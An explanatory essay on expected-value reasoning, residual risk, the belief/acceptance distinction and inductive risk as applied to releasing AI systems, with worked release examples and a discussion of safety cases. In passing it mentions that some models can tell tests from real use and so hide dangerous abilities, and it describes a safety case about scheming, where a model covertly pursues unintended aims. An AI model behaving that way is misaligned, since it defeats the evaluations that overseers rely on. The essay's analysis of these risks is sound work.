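# Expected-Value Reasoning and the Acceptance of Residual Risk in AI Deployment

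## What is decided when an AI system is released with known risk

Expected-value reasoning is a method for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. The chooser lists each option's possible outcomes, assigns each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. The sum is the option's *expected value*, and the method recommends the option with the highest expected value. An AI developer usually has to choose between releasing a system that will probably work well but might do serious harm, and holding it back.

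In 2025, several AI companies released new models after their own tests had failed to rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards before release, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international bodies. On that account, the companies accepted the remaining risk without anyone having ruled out the danger.

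*Deployment* means making an AI system available for use, either inside the developer or to the public. According to the survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the most advanced systems often go to a developer's own staff first, and outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than on public release.

The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two quantitative senses that people often mix: the probability of an unwanted event, and that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. Safety engineers consider probability and severity together, and "risk" here means that combination. *Failure probability* means the probability that a deployed system causes the serious harm under discussion over a stated period. The length of the period matters because the chance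 of failure accumulates. A system with a 5% chance of failing in any one year has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten years, if the years are independent of each other.

The failure probability of a bridge or an aircraft engine may be based on decades of records. A new AI system usually has no such records, so its failure probability is somebody's *credence*, a degree of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that something holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, an introduction to how engineers estimate the chance of failure, Paté-Cornell (2025) recommends using this kind of probability where statistics are lacking and basing it on whatever information exists, including expert judgement. Two well-informed people can therefore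 give different failure probabilities for the same system without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

### What the safeguards leave behind

*Residual risk*, the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place, is never zero. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for drafters of product standards, assumes that every product contains hazards and keeps some residual risk. The guide advises drafters to avoid the word "safe" where possible, because the public takes it as a promise that nothing can go wrong, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

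Some risk survives protective measures, both for general reasons and for reasons particular to AI. ISO/IEC rank these measures by how well they last, with hazard-free design first, then guards, then instructions to the user. Guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may ignore instructions. Hazard-free design is hard to achieve in AI. The nearest equivalent is a model that never learned the dangerous material, but Ziosi and colleagues describe filtering training data as costly and prone to error, and as working better for complex scientific knowledge than for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Developers therefore rely on guards. Tests should show how well the guards work, but some models can now distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. Developers can also guard only against risks they have thought of. The IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk* reproduces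 an international standard's definition of the term, including a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk.

How much risk remains also depends on whose safeguards one counts. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in an international engineering vocabulary, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user's. A company that sells access to a model may assume that its business customers will add their own filters. If they don't, the public faces the larger risk that remains after the company's measures alone.

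To justify a release despite all this, a developer can write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has to show that the residual risk is low enough, which requires some view of what "enough" is. The British nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI developers have adopted the term but left out much of the method. They point out that an aircraft is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, whereas safety cases for AI tend to rest on the developer having looked for problems at the end and found none. This criticism seems fair, though even a thorough safety case cannot exclude a failure that nobody foresaw.

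### A release with a 5% chance of failure

Suppose a developer has finished a system and must decide whether to release it. Releasing it gains 1 unit if the system works and loses 30 if it fails, and the probability of failure over the period in question is 5%. Withholding the system counts as 0. The unit can be money, lives or anything else, as long as it is the same for gains and losses.

| Outcome of release | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
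|---|---|---|---|
| The system works | 0.95 | +1 | +0.95 |
| The system fails | 0.05 | −30 | −1.50 |
| Expected value | | | **−0.55** |

Since −0.55 is less than 0, withholding the system is the better choice under this method, even though the system will very probably work. The method weights each outcome strictly in proportion to its probability. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of an act with a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone, which under this rule is five times worse than an act with a 1 in 50 chance.

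Each number in the example is a summary, and each leaves something out.

The 5% figure doesn't show whether it came from a long record of use or an engineer's hunch, and the multiplication gives the same result either way. Using one figure also wrongly treats "failure" as a single event.

The 30 is an average over everything that might go wrong. A failure that always causes a loss of 30 gives this figure, and so does one that causes a loss of 3 ten times out of eleven and 300 the eleventh. The figure also puts different kinds of harm on one scale, so somebody has to decide first how much each kind counts relative to the others. Ziosi and colleagues list economic loss from cyberattacks, physical harm from weapons, erosion of trust, and violations of rights such as privacy, and they note that these may seem to have no common measure.

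The figure of 1 does not show who receives the gain, or whether holding the system back would eliminate the gain or only delay it.

Setting the value of not releasing to 0 is a harmless choice of starting point, but it makes the other two values differences from whatever happens if the developer holds back. If a competitor is about to release a similar system anyway, some of the harm will occur regardless, and the developer should count only the harm this release adds, its *marginal risk*. If nobody else is close to releasing one, the whole 30 belongs in the calculation. Two developers with identical systems could therefore honestly enter different losses.

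The release ends at +1 or at −30, never at the expected value of −0.55. Nineteen times out of twenty it ends at +1, and the cautious party appears to have been wrong. An expected value averages the possible outcomes, so it does not show how far apart they are. Paté-Cornell considers it useful to someone who cares about average losses but insufficient for someone averse to risk, who gives extra weight to the extremes. At a failure probability of 5%, both would withhold the system. At 3%, the expected value becomes 0.97 − 0.90, or +0.07, which favours release, but a risk-averse person may well refuse to stake 30 units for an average gain of 0.07.

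### When a failure probability is negligible

Defenders and opponents of a release often disagree about whether the remaining chance of failure is negligible, and the dispute is hard to settle unless the word is tied to the release decision. It is therefore useful to call a failure probability *non-negligible* when a developer who would release the system if failure were impossible should withhold it given the actual chance.

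By that test, a 5% chance of failure is non-negligible in the example, since it turns a gain of 1 into an expected loss of 0.55. If the loss from failure were 10 instead, the expected value would be 0.95 − 0.50, or +0.45. The risk reduces the value of the release by more than half, but releasing is still better than withholding, so 5% is negligible for this decision. If the loss were 10,000, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure would be far too high, because the expected value would be 0.999 − 10, or about −9. The probability at which the expected value changes sign, the *threshold probability*, depends on how the loss compares with the gain. With the original stakes, it is just above 3%.

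This convention conflicts with an older idea in regulation, the "de minimis" risk, which is a risk so small that regulators may ignore it whatever the activity. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued against that idea because nobody should judge a technology's risks apart from its benefits. The figures above support him, but they also show how assessing risks separately can mislead. Suppose the system has five independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 1%, and failure causes a total loss of 30, whether one or several occur. If only one of these risks is counted, the release has an expected value of +0.69 and the risk looks negligible. With all five counted, the probability of failure is about 4.9% and the expected value is about −0.52. A developer who checks the five one at a time will approve them all and release at an expected loss. This is a practical concern, because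 Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and leave the criteria for the total unstated or missing.

### Three questions in one verdict

In the standard procedure for managing risk, an organisation estimates the risk, compares it with criteria it set beforehand, and reduces the risk further if it does not meet them. Once the risk is "acceptable", the system can be released. In calling the risk acceptable, the organisation has to answer three different questions: whether the system is safe, whether releasing it is the best available option, and whether it is permissible for this developer to expose these people to the risk.

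Whether the system is safe depends on the system, its use, and the level of risk considered tolerable. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context based on the current values of society. A finding of safety therefore combines an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is with a judgment, which no measurement can supply, that the risk is tolerable. The definition does not specify who makes that judgment. Paté-Cornell wants the estimate kept separate from the decision maker's preferences, because doubling the gain from the release would not change a 5% probability of failure. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the American nuclear regulator, recommend attempting this but conclude that complete separation is often impossible, because people's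 values influence which facts they look for. A developer that is keen to launch, for example, can choose which tests to run.

Whether release is the best act depends on how it compares with the alternatives, and the answer can change even if the system does not. If the gain rises from 1 to 100, the expected value of release becomes 95 − 1.5, or +93.5, though the system is no safer. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that no single number can express "acceptable risk" for a society, because people choose among options, and an option is acceptable only in comparison with the others available. They add that the way someone defines the problem, including the options they list, often determines the result. "Release or withhold" is one such definition. If a system with a 1% probability of failure is worth +0.69 when released today, and three more months of work would cut that probability to 0.1%,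 the later release is worth about +0.97. Waiting is then better unless the delay itself reduces that value by more than about 0.28. A developer that considers neither delay nor release to a small group of vetted users will find that releasing now is better than withholding, and may treat the question as settled.

Even when the system meets a reasonable standard and no other option has a higher expected value, there is still the question of whether the developer may impose the risk on other people. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, separates the ethical problem of when someone may impose a risk on society from the problems of defining and evaluating risk, and observes that people choose such risks much less freely than they choose what to eat. Hansson (2013), in *Risk*, also asks whether the consent of the people exposed justifies the exposure, and what a fair distribution of risks would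 require. Expected value leaves out both consent and fairness because it adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are. The release discussed earlier had a failure probability of 3% and an expected value of +0.07. If the developer collects the whole gain and people outside the company bear the whole loss, the developer's share of that value is +0.97 and the outsiders' share is −0.90. The total is positive, but the outsiders have no reason of their own to agree to the release.

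## Believing that a system is safe and acting as if it were

The companies that released models in 2025 without having ruled out a biological danger could decide to do so without believing that the models were harmless. People often act on claims they do not believe, and philosophers distinguish *belief*, which is taking a claim to be true in response to apparent evidence, from *acceptance*, which is deciding to use a claim as a premise in planning and action, whether or not one believes it. A developer who announces that a system is safe may be reporting either, and a listener who mistakes acceptance for belief will assume that the developer has evidence that may not exist.

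### Belief and acceptance

The distinction owes much to L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Cohen treats belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it. He treats acceptance as a policy of using something as a premise in a particular context, "whether or not one feels it to be true". He asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror who has read about an inadmissible confession in a newspaper may feel certain that the defendant is guilty and still accept his innocence when voting.

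Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, reaches a similar distinction through the study of planning. In one of his examples, a person must decide whether to do a construction project all at once or in two stages, when each subcontractor can give only a range of likely costs. Suppose there are five subcontractors, each quoting between $10,000 and $14,000, and the planner has $65,000. He takes for granted that each will charge the top of its range, for a total of $70,000, so he splits the project. If he had to bet on the final cost, he would guess nearer to $60,000. He plans on the higher figure, which he does not believe, because running out of money halfway would be worse than building in stages.

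Bratman describes other pressures on what people take for granted, besides the unequal harms of different errors. A person may assume out of loyalty that a friend is innocent of a crime when drawing up a guest list, but refuse to assume it when sitting on the jury. A soldier who doubts that he will survive the day still takes his survival for granted when he plans his tour of the battlefield, because he could not plan otherwise.

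Paglieri argues in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* that these examples reveal nothing new. The builder believes that the highest cost is unlikely but possible, and he badly wants to avoid financial trouble. In Paglieri's view, that belief and that goal explain the builder's behavior without a separate state of mind called acceptance. Paglieri may be right about the psychology, but it makes little difference to a release decision. On either account the $70,000 is not a forecast, and quoting it as one would mislead people. Paglieri's objection also suggests a useful check on developers, who should be able to write down the beliefs and goals behind anything they accept. A developer who can't name them probably has no good reason for accepting it.

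Acceptance can also include some belief. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), which Paglieri discusses, the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen holds that a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe what it implies about observable things, and can leave open whether the unobservable particles it describes exist. The scientist also commits to using the theory's concepts to deal with whatever turns up. This commitment is neither true nor false, though later results may vindicate it. Similarly, a security engineer might commit to working with a simplified model of attackers because she believes it predicts which attacks will succeed, without believing that it describes how attackers think.

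The two attitudes differ in four ways that matter for decisions about safety.

| | Belief | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Arises without a decision; people cannot believe at will | People choose it, within limits |
| Context | Stays the same from one setting to another | Can hold in one setting and not in another |
| Degree | Ranges from a hunch to certainty | All or nothing: a claim is among the premises or it isn't |
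| Evidence | Normally shifts by itself as evidence arrives | Stays until someone withdraws it |

An example in Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* shows the limits on choosing what to accept. The captain of a defending American football team thinks a run up the middle is the most likely play. He doesn't feel sure of it, but he accepts it and lines up his players accordingly. He could not have accepted that the quarterback would take the ball and run the wrong way.

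In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter illustrates how acceptance depends on context with the example of a lawyer who believes her client is guilty. The lawyer accepts his innocence in the courtroom but does not need to at brunch with friends. On Soter's account, she still believes he is guilty but prevents that belief from having its usual effects on her reasoning and behaviour. Soter's evidence that people can do this is indirect, because it comes from research on how they regulate their emotions.

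A person can also accept a probability. An engineer whose estimate is "somewhere between 2% and 10%" has to put a single number into an expected-value calculation. Lennertz argues in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* that settling on a precise figure amounts to accepting a claim about probabilities. The 5% in the earlier release example could easily be such a figure.

Believing that a system is safe and acting as if it were respond differently to evidence, and in a company this is probably the most troublesome difference between them. A worrying test result will lower an engineer's confidence without any effort on her part. But if the launch plan assumes that the model cannot write working malware, that assumption will stay in the plan until someone deletes it.

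### Reasons to believe and reasons to accept

The philosopher Richard Foley imagined an offer of a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat. The money would be an excellent reason to want to believe this, but it isn't evidence that the earth is flat. An *evidential reason* bears on whether a claim is true, as a photograph of the earth from orbit does. A *prudential reason* (also called practical or pragmatic) bears on whether believing or accepting the claim would have good results. The million dollars is a prudential reason, but philosophers disagree about whether it is a reason to *believe* anything.

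Evidentialists say that a bribe to believe that the earth is flat is not a reason to believe it. In *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Shah (2006) starts from the observation that anyone who asks whether to believe that it is snowing immediately turns to asking whether it is snowing, and looks outside. Shah then argues that something can be a person's reason for a belief only if it could move that person towards the belief by serving as a premise in deliberation about whether to hold it. The bribe fails this condition because thinking about the money doesn't lead to the conclusion that the earth is flat. Shah's explanation is that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true.

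Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, reaches the same conclusion by asking what would make a person give up a belief. He imagines an agnostic who calculates that religious belief would benefit her, immerses herself in ritual and the company of believers, and eventually becomes convinced. Then a despot seizes power and starts persecuting believers. She goes on believing even though belief no longer benefits her, which suggests that her belief was never based on that benefit. If the despot had arrived while she was still trying to convert, she would have stopped trying. The expected benefit was her reason for trying to acquire the belief, and a person can have good reasons for a project that ends in an unreasonable belief. Kelly claims only to have shifted the burden of argument onto those who disagree, not to have proved his case.

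Pragmatists reply that evidentialists confuse what can move people with what people have reason to do. Foley grants that bribes don't produce beliefs, but he regards this as a fact about human psychology and thinks a bribe can still be a reason to believe. A pragmatist can also accept Shah's standard of correctness but deny that it settles what people have reason to believe. A chess move is correct only if the rules allow it, but a player whose opponent is holding a gun may have a very good reason to make an illegal one. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, goes further and holds that being evidence for a claim is never enough to make a consideration a genuine reason to believe it. Rinard also doubts that any argument for pragmatism could win over people who start out as evidentialists, and the dispute looks like a stalemate.

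A release decision does not require settling whether prudential reasons can justify belief, because both sides of that debate can allow prudential reasons for *acceptance*. Kelly explicitly allows them. If a disaster is unlikely but only extensive preparation would save people from it, they may decide to plan on the supposition that it will happen, and whether that is rational depends on the expected consequences of supposing it. Shah observes that people considering whether to assume something, unlike people considering whether to believe it, are not yet committed to judging it by its truth. Pragmatists, who think that a bribe can justify a belief, have no reason to object when it justifies a premise in a plan. Shaffer (2017), in *A Thoroughly Modern Wager*, recasts Pascal's wager on the existence of God as a choice about acceptance, on the ground that nobody can simply choose to believe.

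### A shipowner with doubts

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford opened his essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) with a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knows that the ship is old and poorly built, and he suspects that he ought to pay for an overhaul. But he tells himself that it has survived many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to doubt the honesty of shipbuilders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence before him. He adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived.

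The owner wanted to avoid the cost of an overhaul, but it is not obvious how this motive could produce a sincere belief that the ship was sound. According to one theory of self-deception, people require more or less evidence for a claim depending on how bad it would be to wrongly accept or wrongly reject it. Lynch (2022) argues in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* that this theory probably describes what people accept rather than what they believe. (The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar point about scientists in 1953, arguing that how much evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis depends partly on how serious a mistake would be.) If Lynch is right, the price of an overhaul could explain why the owner was willing to let the ship sail, but his conviction that it was sound would need another explanation.

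Suppose instead that Clifford's shipowner had kept his doubts, told everyone about them, and sent the ship out on the basis of an expected-value calculation. The ship carries 200 emigrants and has a 5% chance of sinking with everyone aboard. An overhaul would cost £2,000 and cut the chance to 1%. Other people can now check his reasoning. A surveyor can dispute the 5%, and the emigrants can ask for their fares back. The owner can also keep investigating. Clifford thought that nobody could investigate a question fairly while holding a strong belief about the answer, or even wishing to hold one. By that standard the owner is in a better position than before, but if he badly wants the ship to sail, that wish may still bias his estimate.

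Admitting his doubts does not make the ship safer. On these figures the expected number of deaths is ten without the overhaul and two with it, whatever the owner believes. Calculating the expected value does not guarantee a good decision either. If he has insured the ship for her full value, he loses nothing when she sinks and saves £2,000 by skipping the overhaul, so he will choose to sail without it if he counts only his own gains and losses. One practical benefit of making him state his doubts is that an insurer who heard them might refuse to cover him. But an owner can be entirely honest about a risk and still be wrong to take it, in this case because he ignored everyone else's losses.

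### Planning on danger and planning on safety

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. For biology, OpenAI defined that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and it applies extra safeguards to any system it treats as High. In the system card, which describes the system's testing and safeguards, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had reached this level and was acting as a precaution. It took the same approach in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

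OpenAI accepted "this model has High capability" as a premise for choosing safeguards, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. It did so because too few safeguards on a dangerous model are worse than too many on a harmless one. Bratman's planner budgeted for the highest quotes for a similar reason. The reasoning is sound, but outsiders can easily mistake the 2025 classification for a finding that a chatbot can guide a novice to a biological weapon.

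The precaution also covered only part of the decision. OpenAI released both systems, so it must also have accepted that the safeguards were good enough. That premise favours release, and if it is false, the public suffers. A developer that is cautious in labelling a model may not be as cautious in judging its safeguards.

A team may plan as if its model were safe because delay is expensive. This is harmless for some purposes. The people who write the documentation and book a venue have to assume that there will be a launch, much as the soldier has to assume that he will be alive in the afternoon. But the premise causes problems when the team uses it in the release decision itself. In the earlier release example, a 5% failure probability gave an expected value of −0.55. Because acceptance is all or nothing, a team that has accepted "the system is safe" as a premise leaves out the row for failure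 and gets +1.

Delay may lose something of value, and the calculation should include that loss. If holding the system back would also lose an opportunity worth 0.6, withholding is worth −0.6 instead of 0, and release at −0.55 becomes slightly better. The team can then truthfully say that it released a system with a 5% chance of serious failure because waiting looked worse, but not that it found the system safe. The loss from waiting is a prudential reason to release the system and has no bearing on whether it will fail.

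A team that reports its acceptance of a risk as a finding of safety does the most damage to people whose stakes differ from its own. Suppose a developer with the stakes of that example estimates a 1% chance of failure and releases the system at an expected value of +0.69. For a hospital that would gain 1 from the same system but lose 300 if it failed, the expected value is 0.99 − 3, or about −2, so the hospital should not deploy it. The hospital can work this out if the developer publishes the 1%, but if the developer publishes only the word "safe", the hospital relies on a decision the developer made for different stakes.

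### Accepting a safety case by deference

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a mismatch of this kind arose. The researchers acted out a decision at an imaginary robotics company whose chief executive wants to use a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had already produced a safety case about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. But that safety case covered only Google's own internal deployments and only severe harm, which the researchers took to mean losses above $1 billion. The robotics company could not simply adopt Google's conclusion, because it wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million and its robots share a workspace with people.

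Barrett and colleagues were mainly interested in how much the person who approves a deployment has to understand. A chief executive cannot reconstruct every argument in a safety case, and they don't expect her to. They distinguish *direct grasp*, where she can explain and defend a part of the case herself, from *warranted deference*, where she can't do that but knows what the part contributes and can say why she trusts the people who produced it. She also keeps a register of what she doesn't understand, recording how far she grasps each item and whether her decision depends on it. She can leave a gap if her decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise she has to fill the gap, justify her deference, or treat it as a reason not to decide.

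A decision-maker who approves a deployment by deferring to its engineers accepts the safety case's main claim, in Cohen's sense of the word. The word of competent engineers is evidence for that claim, but its strength depends on why they gave it. If they believed the claim because of their tests, the tests support her acceptance too. She has no such support if they accepted it because the launch date was fixed, though the sentence she reads may be identical. Barrett and colleagues require grounds for trusting the engineers' understanding of the system, but this doesn't quite cover the problem, because engineers can understand a system thoroughly and still plan on a premise they doubt. It would help if the justification for deferring also recorded whether the engineers believed the claim or only accepted it.

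Long chains of deference make this harder. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers, and they leave open what would justify the chief executive's trust. A caveat can be lost at any step. The engineers may write that the agent is safe provided that the monitoring catches bad code within a day, but the chief executive may hear only that the agent is safe.

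Barrett and colleagues propose defences against a safety case that looks more convincing than it should. The decision-maker tries to defend the safety case without automated help. She looks for doubts that its writers admit in one place and neutralise everywhere else, and if she feels uneasy, she searches for an awkward fact that someone has smoothed over. Clifford's shipowner felt this sort of unease and tried to get rid of it. Nobody yet knows how well such exercises work. A team of four ran the trial over twelve weeks and designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but did not try them on anyone. Still, writing the statements forced team members to admit gaps in their own understanding, even though they had worked on the case directly.

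The trial also changed what the chief executive had to decide. The team had originally planned for general use of the model across the company, but could not build an adequate case for it. They limited the proposal to a coding agent for product development and added controls. In the end they asked for approval only to develop those controls further and gather more evidence, a smaller decision that a weaker case could support.

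## How the stakes set the confidence a safety claim needs

How confident a decision-maker needs to be that a system is safe depends on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be. When the choice is to release or withhold a system, simple algebra gives the exact confidence required.

### The threshold, with and without a cost of waiting

Call the gain from a system that works B, the loss from one that fails L, and the failure probability p, and count withholding as 0. Release then has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL, so it is the better choice when (1 − p)B is greater than pL. Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + L), and dividing by B + L gives

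p < B / (B + L).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 30, the threshold probability of failure is 1/31, or about 3.2%, so the developer needs to be at least 96.8% confident that the system will not fail. A system that might gain $1 million or lose $30 million has the same threshold, because only the ratio of loss to gain matters. The hospital in the earlier example, which would lose 300, needs 99.7% confidence.

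Holding a system back often has a cost of its own. If that cost is D, the developer compares the expected value of release with −D instead of 0, and the same steps give

p < (B + D) / (B + L).

If waiting causes a loss D of 0.6, the threshold rises from 3.2% to 5.2%, which is why a 5% chance of failure became worth taking in the earlier example. When D equals L, the threshold reaches 100%, and releasing a system that is certain to fail is no worse than holding it back. Nick Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence despite a high risk depends on a very large D.

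A company can easily count the same sales twice in this calculation. If it enters its expected sales, worth 1 unit, as the gain from release, and then enters the loss of those sales as the cost of withholding, the threshold rises to 2/31, or about 6.5%, and a system with a 5% chance of failure passes because of the double counting. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives a rule for choosing between two acts that avoids this error. Under this rule, the company multiplies the difference between the two acts' results in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then adds the products.

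Under Jeffrey's rule, much also depends on what would happen if the developer did not release the system. In each row of the table below, the system has a 5% chance of failure, and releasing it is worth +1 if it succeeds and −30 if it fails, as before. The rows differ only in what happens if the developer does not release it.

| If the developer holds back | Difference release makes if the system works | Difference if it fails | Threshold | Advantage of release at 5% |
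|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | +1 | −30 | 3.2% | −0.55 |
| An opportunity worth 0.6 disappears | +1.6 | −29.4 | 5.2% | +0.05 |
| A rival's similar system does 20 units of harm if such systems fail | +1 | −10 | 9.1% | +0.45 |
| The rival's system does that harm, but also brings a gain of 0.8 if such systems work | +0.2 | −10 | 2.0% | −0.31 |

A rival whose system could do most of the harm would probably also deliver most of the benefit. The row with the harmful rival leaves out that benefit, and it will appeal to a developer under competitive pressure because most of the damage would happen anyway. Once the developer counts both, its own release adds little if things go well, and the threshold falls below the original 3.2%. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a weaker argument for release than it sounds, unless there is reason to think the rival's system would be as dangerous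 but much less useful.

### Rudner's argument about evidence

The threshold applies to an act, the release of a system. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that people have to weigh the stakes even earlier, when they decide whether the evidence for a claim is good enough. His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
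2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work as scientists.

Rudner thought earlier arguments for this conclusion were too weak. Some pointed out that scientists use their values to choose what to study, but a critic can reply that this choice comes before the science begins. Others pointed out that scientists have biases, but a critic can reply that bias is a fault good scientists try to reduce. Rudner's argument is harder to dismiss in these ways because deciding whether the evidence is sufficient is part of testing the hypothesis.

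Rudner compares the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The threshold formula can be used to calculate how much confidence each claim needs. If wrongly passing the drug would be 999 times as bad as rightly passing it would be good, the manufacturer needs 99.9% confidence. If the ratio for the buckles is only four to one, 80% is enough. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the claim that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not demanded a higher one. He wondered, too, whether anyone had consciously considered the question in that form.

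Philosophers now call the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Rudner thought scientists would be more objective if they stated their value judgments about this risk, because they would otherwise make those judgments haphazardly.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey agreed that the stakes matter, but he concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That may be enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but not for a doctor inoculating children. Accepting the claim for everyone would mislead the doctor, while rejecting it for everyone because it falls short of the doctor's stricter standard would mislead the vet. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist should either give both of them the probability and let them decide, or make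 a separate decision for each use. He drew on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's view that what people call accepting a hypothesis is really choosing an act.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and that accepting it requires a value judgment like any other. Jeffrey replied that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis either. In practice, this leads to a short series of estimates rather than an endless regress of probabilities about probabilities. An engineer who estimates a 5% failure probability may be 90% confident that her test questions resemble real use and 95% confident that the graders marked the answers correctly, and then have nothing left to estimate. She will still take some things for granted, such as that the test logs are complete, so Jeffrey probably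 can't eliminate acceptance altogether, but he can limit it to matters that hardly anyone disputes.

Jeffrey listed difficulties that he thought might be fatal to his view. The view requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and even with one it would be hard to put into practice. It also does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

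Jeffrey's advice seems right for safety claims wherever a system's users have different stakes. A developer who reports a 5% failure probability can add that deployment is worthwhile only for someone who stands to lose less than 19 times what they would gain, because 0.95 divided by 0.05 is 19. Customers can check their own stakes against that figure, so the developer doesn't have to guess them.

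### Deciding what to believe

Isaac Levi also objected to Rudner's argument, in *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (2010), an essay that first appeared in 1960. Levi kept the premise that Jeffrey rejected, that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but he separated deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. In his view, only decisions about how to act have to take practical consequences into account. A scientist who wants only the truth still has to choose how cautious to be, but she can do so without considering who would profit from her conclusion. If the evidence does not meet her standard, she can suspend judgment. The philosopher Audi examined Rudner's argument in light of Levi's distinction and found that none of the arguments he considered was conclusive.

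Levi's option of suspending judgment is useful when a safety test finds nothing. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack and gets no clear sign that it can. On Levi's approach, this result doesn't justify believing that the model can't, particularly if the test was small. The developer may have to keep saying that it doesn't know. But it can't suspend the release decision in the same way, because holding the system back while gathering evidence is also an act with benefits and drawbacks.

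Douglas sides with Rudner in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Her best-known example concerns dioxin, a toxic chemical. As *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) describes it, toxicologists have to choose a level of statistical significance before they can say whether dioxin raised cancer rates in laboratory animals. A lenient level produces more false alarms, which can lead to needless regulation and costs for industry, while a strict level misses more real effects, which can harm public health. Douglas thinks toxicologists should consider both harms when they choose the level.

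Douglas also thinks that such choices arise while scientists are collecting data, for instance when a pathologist decides whether a borderline tissue sample is cancerous. Safety testers face similar choices. Suppose they try 1,000 times to get dangerous instructions out of a model, and graders judge that 15 of the answers are clearly dangerous and 40 are borderline. The model's rate of dangerous answers is 1.5% if the graders count the borderline answers as harmless and 5.5% if they count them as dangerous. If the limit is 3%, whether the model passes depends on how they count those answers. Jeffrey could reply that the testers should report both figures. That is good advice, but a decision-maker who sees only "1.5%" will not know that the graders chose to count the borderline answers as harmless.

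*The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) explains the limit Douglas sets on how values may influence what scientists believe. Values play a *direct* role when someone believes a claim because it would be good if it were true, and Douglas rules this out. They play an *indirect* role when they help settle how much evidence is enough. Magnus points out that the two roles involve different values. Scientists may legitimately consider how good or bad it would be to believe or not believe the claim, both if it is true and if it is false. For a claim that a system is safe, these considerations include the harm from believing it when the system is dangerous and the benefits lost by doubting it when the system is safe, but not how good it would be for the system to be safe.

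The threshold formula separates the cost of delay, D, from the estimated probability of failure. If delay is expensive, a developer can enter a larger D, but it can't use that expense to justify a lower probability estimate. Either change could lead to release, but only the change to D gives outsiders a figure they can see and dispute.

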